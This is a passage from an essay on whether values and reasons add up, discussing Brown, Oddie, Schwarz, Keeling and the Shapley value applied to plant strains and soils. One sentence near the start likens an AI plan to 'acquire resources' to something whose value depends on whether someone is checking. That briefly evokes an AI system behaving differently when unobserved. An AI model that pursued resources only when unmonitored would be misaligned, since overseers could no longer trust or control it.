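In his view, additivity matters only when the parts can exist on their own. A painter can cut a painting in half and hang one half, so the value of that half matters. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, neither half has that contrast alone, and additivity is probably false. But a happy person is always either virtuous or not, so happiness never occurs on its own. Someone deciding whether to make a stranger happy should therefore weigh the value of each complete situation by its probability, and needs no separate value for happiness.

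Learned value estimates involve both kinds of part. A reward model can score one sentence of an answer by itself, just as half of the painting can be judged alone. "Acquire resources" is more like happiness, because in any actual plan someone is either checking or not checking.

Brown also discusses a stricter proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie, who requires the parts to be independent factors, so that every option for one can occur with every option for the others. In Kant's case, the total isn't additive in virtue and happiness, but it is additive in virtue and getting what one deserves. With the values above, virtue adds 4 and getting what one deserves adds 2. If being both virtuous and happy is instead worth 10 and the other three situations are worth 0, no choice of independent factors makes the values additive. Two independent yes-or-no factors can describe four situations in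 only three ways, and all three fail here. The same is true of R and E.

Brown finds Oddie's requirement arbitrary, partly because a set of five possible situations can't be divided into independent factors. But without some requirement like it, no pattern of values could count against additivity.

### Additivity as a rule for thinking about value

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends additivity for ultimate bearers of value, the things a person values for their own sake. Schwarz likes riding his bike and listening to music, but not doing both at once, because that prevents him from focusing on what he is doing, which he also values. He explains Kant's view in the same way as Oddie, by adding a value of getting what one deserves.

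A critic could object, as a reader objected to Byrnes, that Schwarz adds a new value whenever he meets a counterexample. Schwarz accepts something close to this. He calls additivity a "regulative structural constraint" rather than a substantive hypothesis. He thinks that when values seem not to add up, we should conclude that we haven't yet found what we ultimately care about. If nothing else works, the complete situation can be the only thing that has value.

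He bases this on separability, the condition that replacing one component with another always moves the total value in the same direction. Given some technical assumptions, a separable ranking has an additive representation. A commenter on his post questioned the assumption that changes in a single component can match any value between two others. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values may form two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that the assumption might fail.

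Adding new bearers also creates a problem. If the list contains virtue, happiness and getting what one deserves, the first two determine the third, so nobody can change one component and keep the other two fixed. Separability is then a very weak constraint. Schwarz's approach may still be useful to someone examining their own values, because it encourages them to look for the reason behind an interaction, but an outside observer can't use it to tell whether an interaction exists.

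### Reasons that count only together

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Geoff Keeling argues against adding up reasons. On the model he criticises, a person ought to do something if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. The model adds a factor's weight when the factor holds and subtracts it when it doesn't.

Suppose you should buy a plant only if it both needs little water and flowers in summer. If each factor has a weight of 1, added when the factor holds and subtracted when it doesn't, the total is 2 when both hold, 0 when one does and −2 when neither does. Buying only when the total is above 0 gives the right answer. Now suppose you need baked beans and a purple scarf, and should enter a shop if it sells at least one of them. The totals are the same, but now you should also act when the total is 0. Keeling proves that no choice of weights lets a single threshold rule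 handle both cases.

Counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 doesn't solve the problem. If the total must not exceed 0 when only one factor is present, neither weight can be positive, so the total can't exceed 0 when both are present. The model therefore can't represent cases where both factors are needed.

Adding a constant to the total would help. If absent factors count as 0 and the weights are 1, a constant of −1.5 gives the right answers for the plant and −0.5 for the shop. Keeling objects that the constant doesn't correspond to anything we notice when we deliberate, and that nothing in the model explains why it differs between the two cases. But the constant could stand for ordinary reasons against acting, such as the price of a plant or the small effort of entering a shop. Keeling's dilemma applies only when such background reasons balance, which is doubtful in his own examples.

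The dilemma also concerns yes-or-no verdicts. With a constant of −1.5, the reasons for buying the plant add exactly, although neither is enough alone. A pattern of yes-or-no decisions can therefore look as if two reasons interact when their weights simply add, as with the hidden tally for R and E.

### What the Shapley value adds

The Shapley value gives a number in the case where Lewontin thought there was none. For strain B in rich soil, with strain A in poor soil as the baseline, the credits are (−40 + 40)/2 = 0 cm for the strain and (100 + 20)/2 = 60 cm for the soil.

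These are also the differences between the averages in the first field, where both strains averaged 90 cm and the soils averaged 60 and 120. With two ingredients the match is exact, because the Shapley value is an ingredient's average effect in an imaginary population where the other ingredient is present half the time. With more ingredients, the imaginary population contains backgrounds of every size in equal proportions. Lewontin's objection to the analysis of variance therefore applies to the Shapley value too. In the second field, where nearly all the plants are in rich soil, a grower who took the strain's credit of 0 to mean that strain doesn't matter, and so chose strain A, would lose almost 40 cm per plant.

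In Sober's physical example, the Shapley value gives the right contributions because the order in which forces are added makes no difference, but physicists already know those contributions. Where causes interact, the way the Shapley value divides credit depends on the symmetry axiom. Splitting the price of a wall equally between the bricklayer and the man who mixed the mortar might be fair, but it wouldn't show that each man built half of it.

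Once someone has chosen the baseline, the average over orders is as much a fact about the four heights as any entry in the table. But a plant doesn't receive its genes and its soil in one order or the other, so giving the two orders equal weight is the analyst's choice. The weighted Shapley value can weight the orders differently using the same four heights, and Luo and colleagues also make a different choice when they change their rule for dividing responsibility.

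Using the Shapley value therefore replaces Lewontin's question, and Sober's question about contributions, with one about fair division. That question is better for some purposes, such as sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players or dividing damages in court. But a grower choosing between a new strain and better soil has nothing to divide, and needs to look at the four heights.
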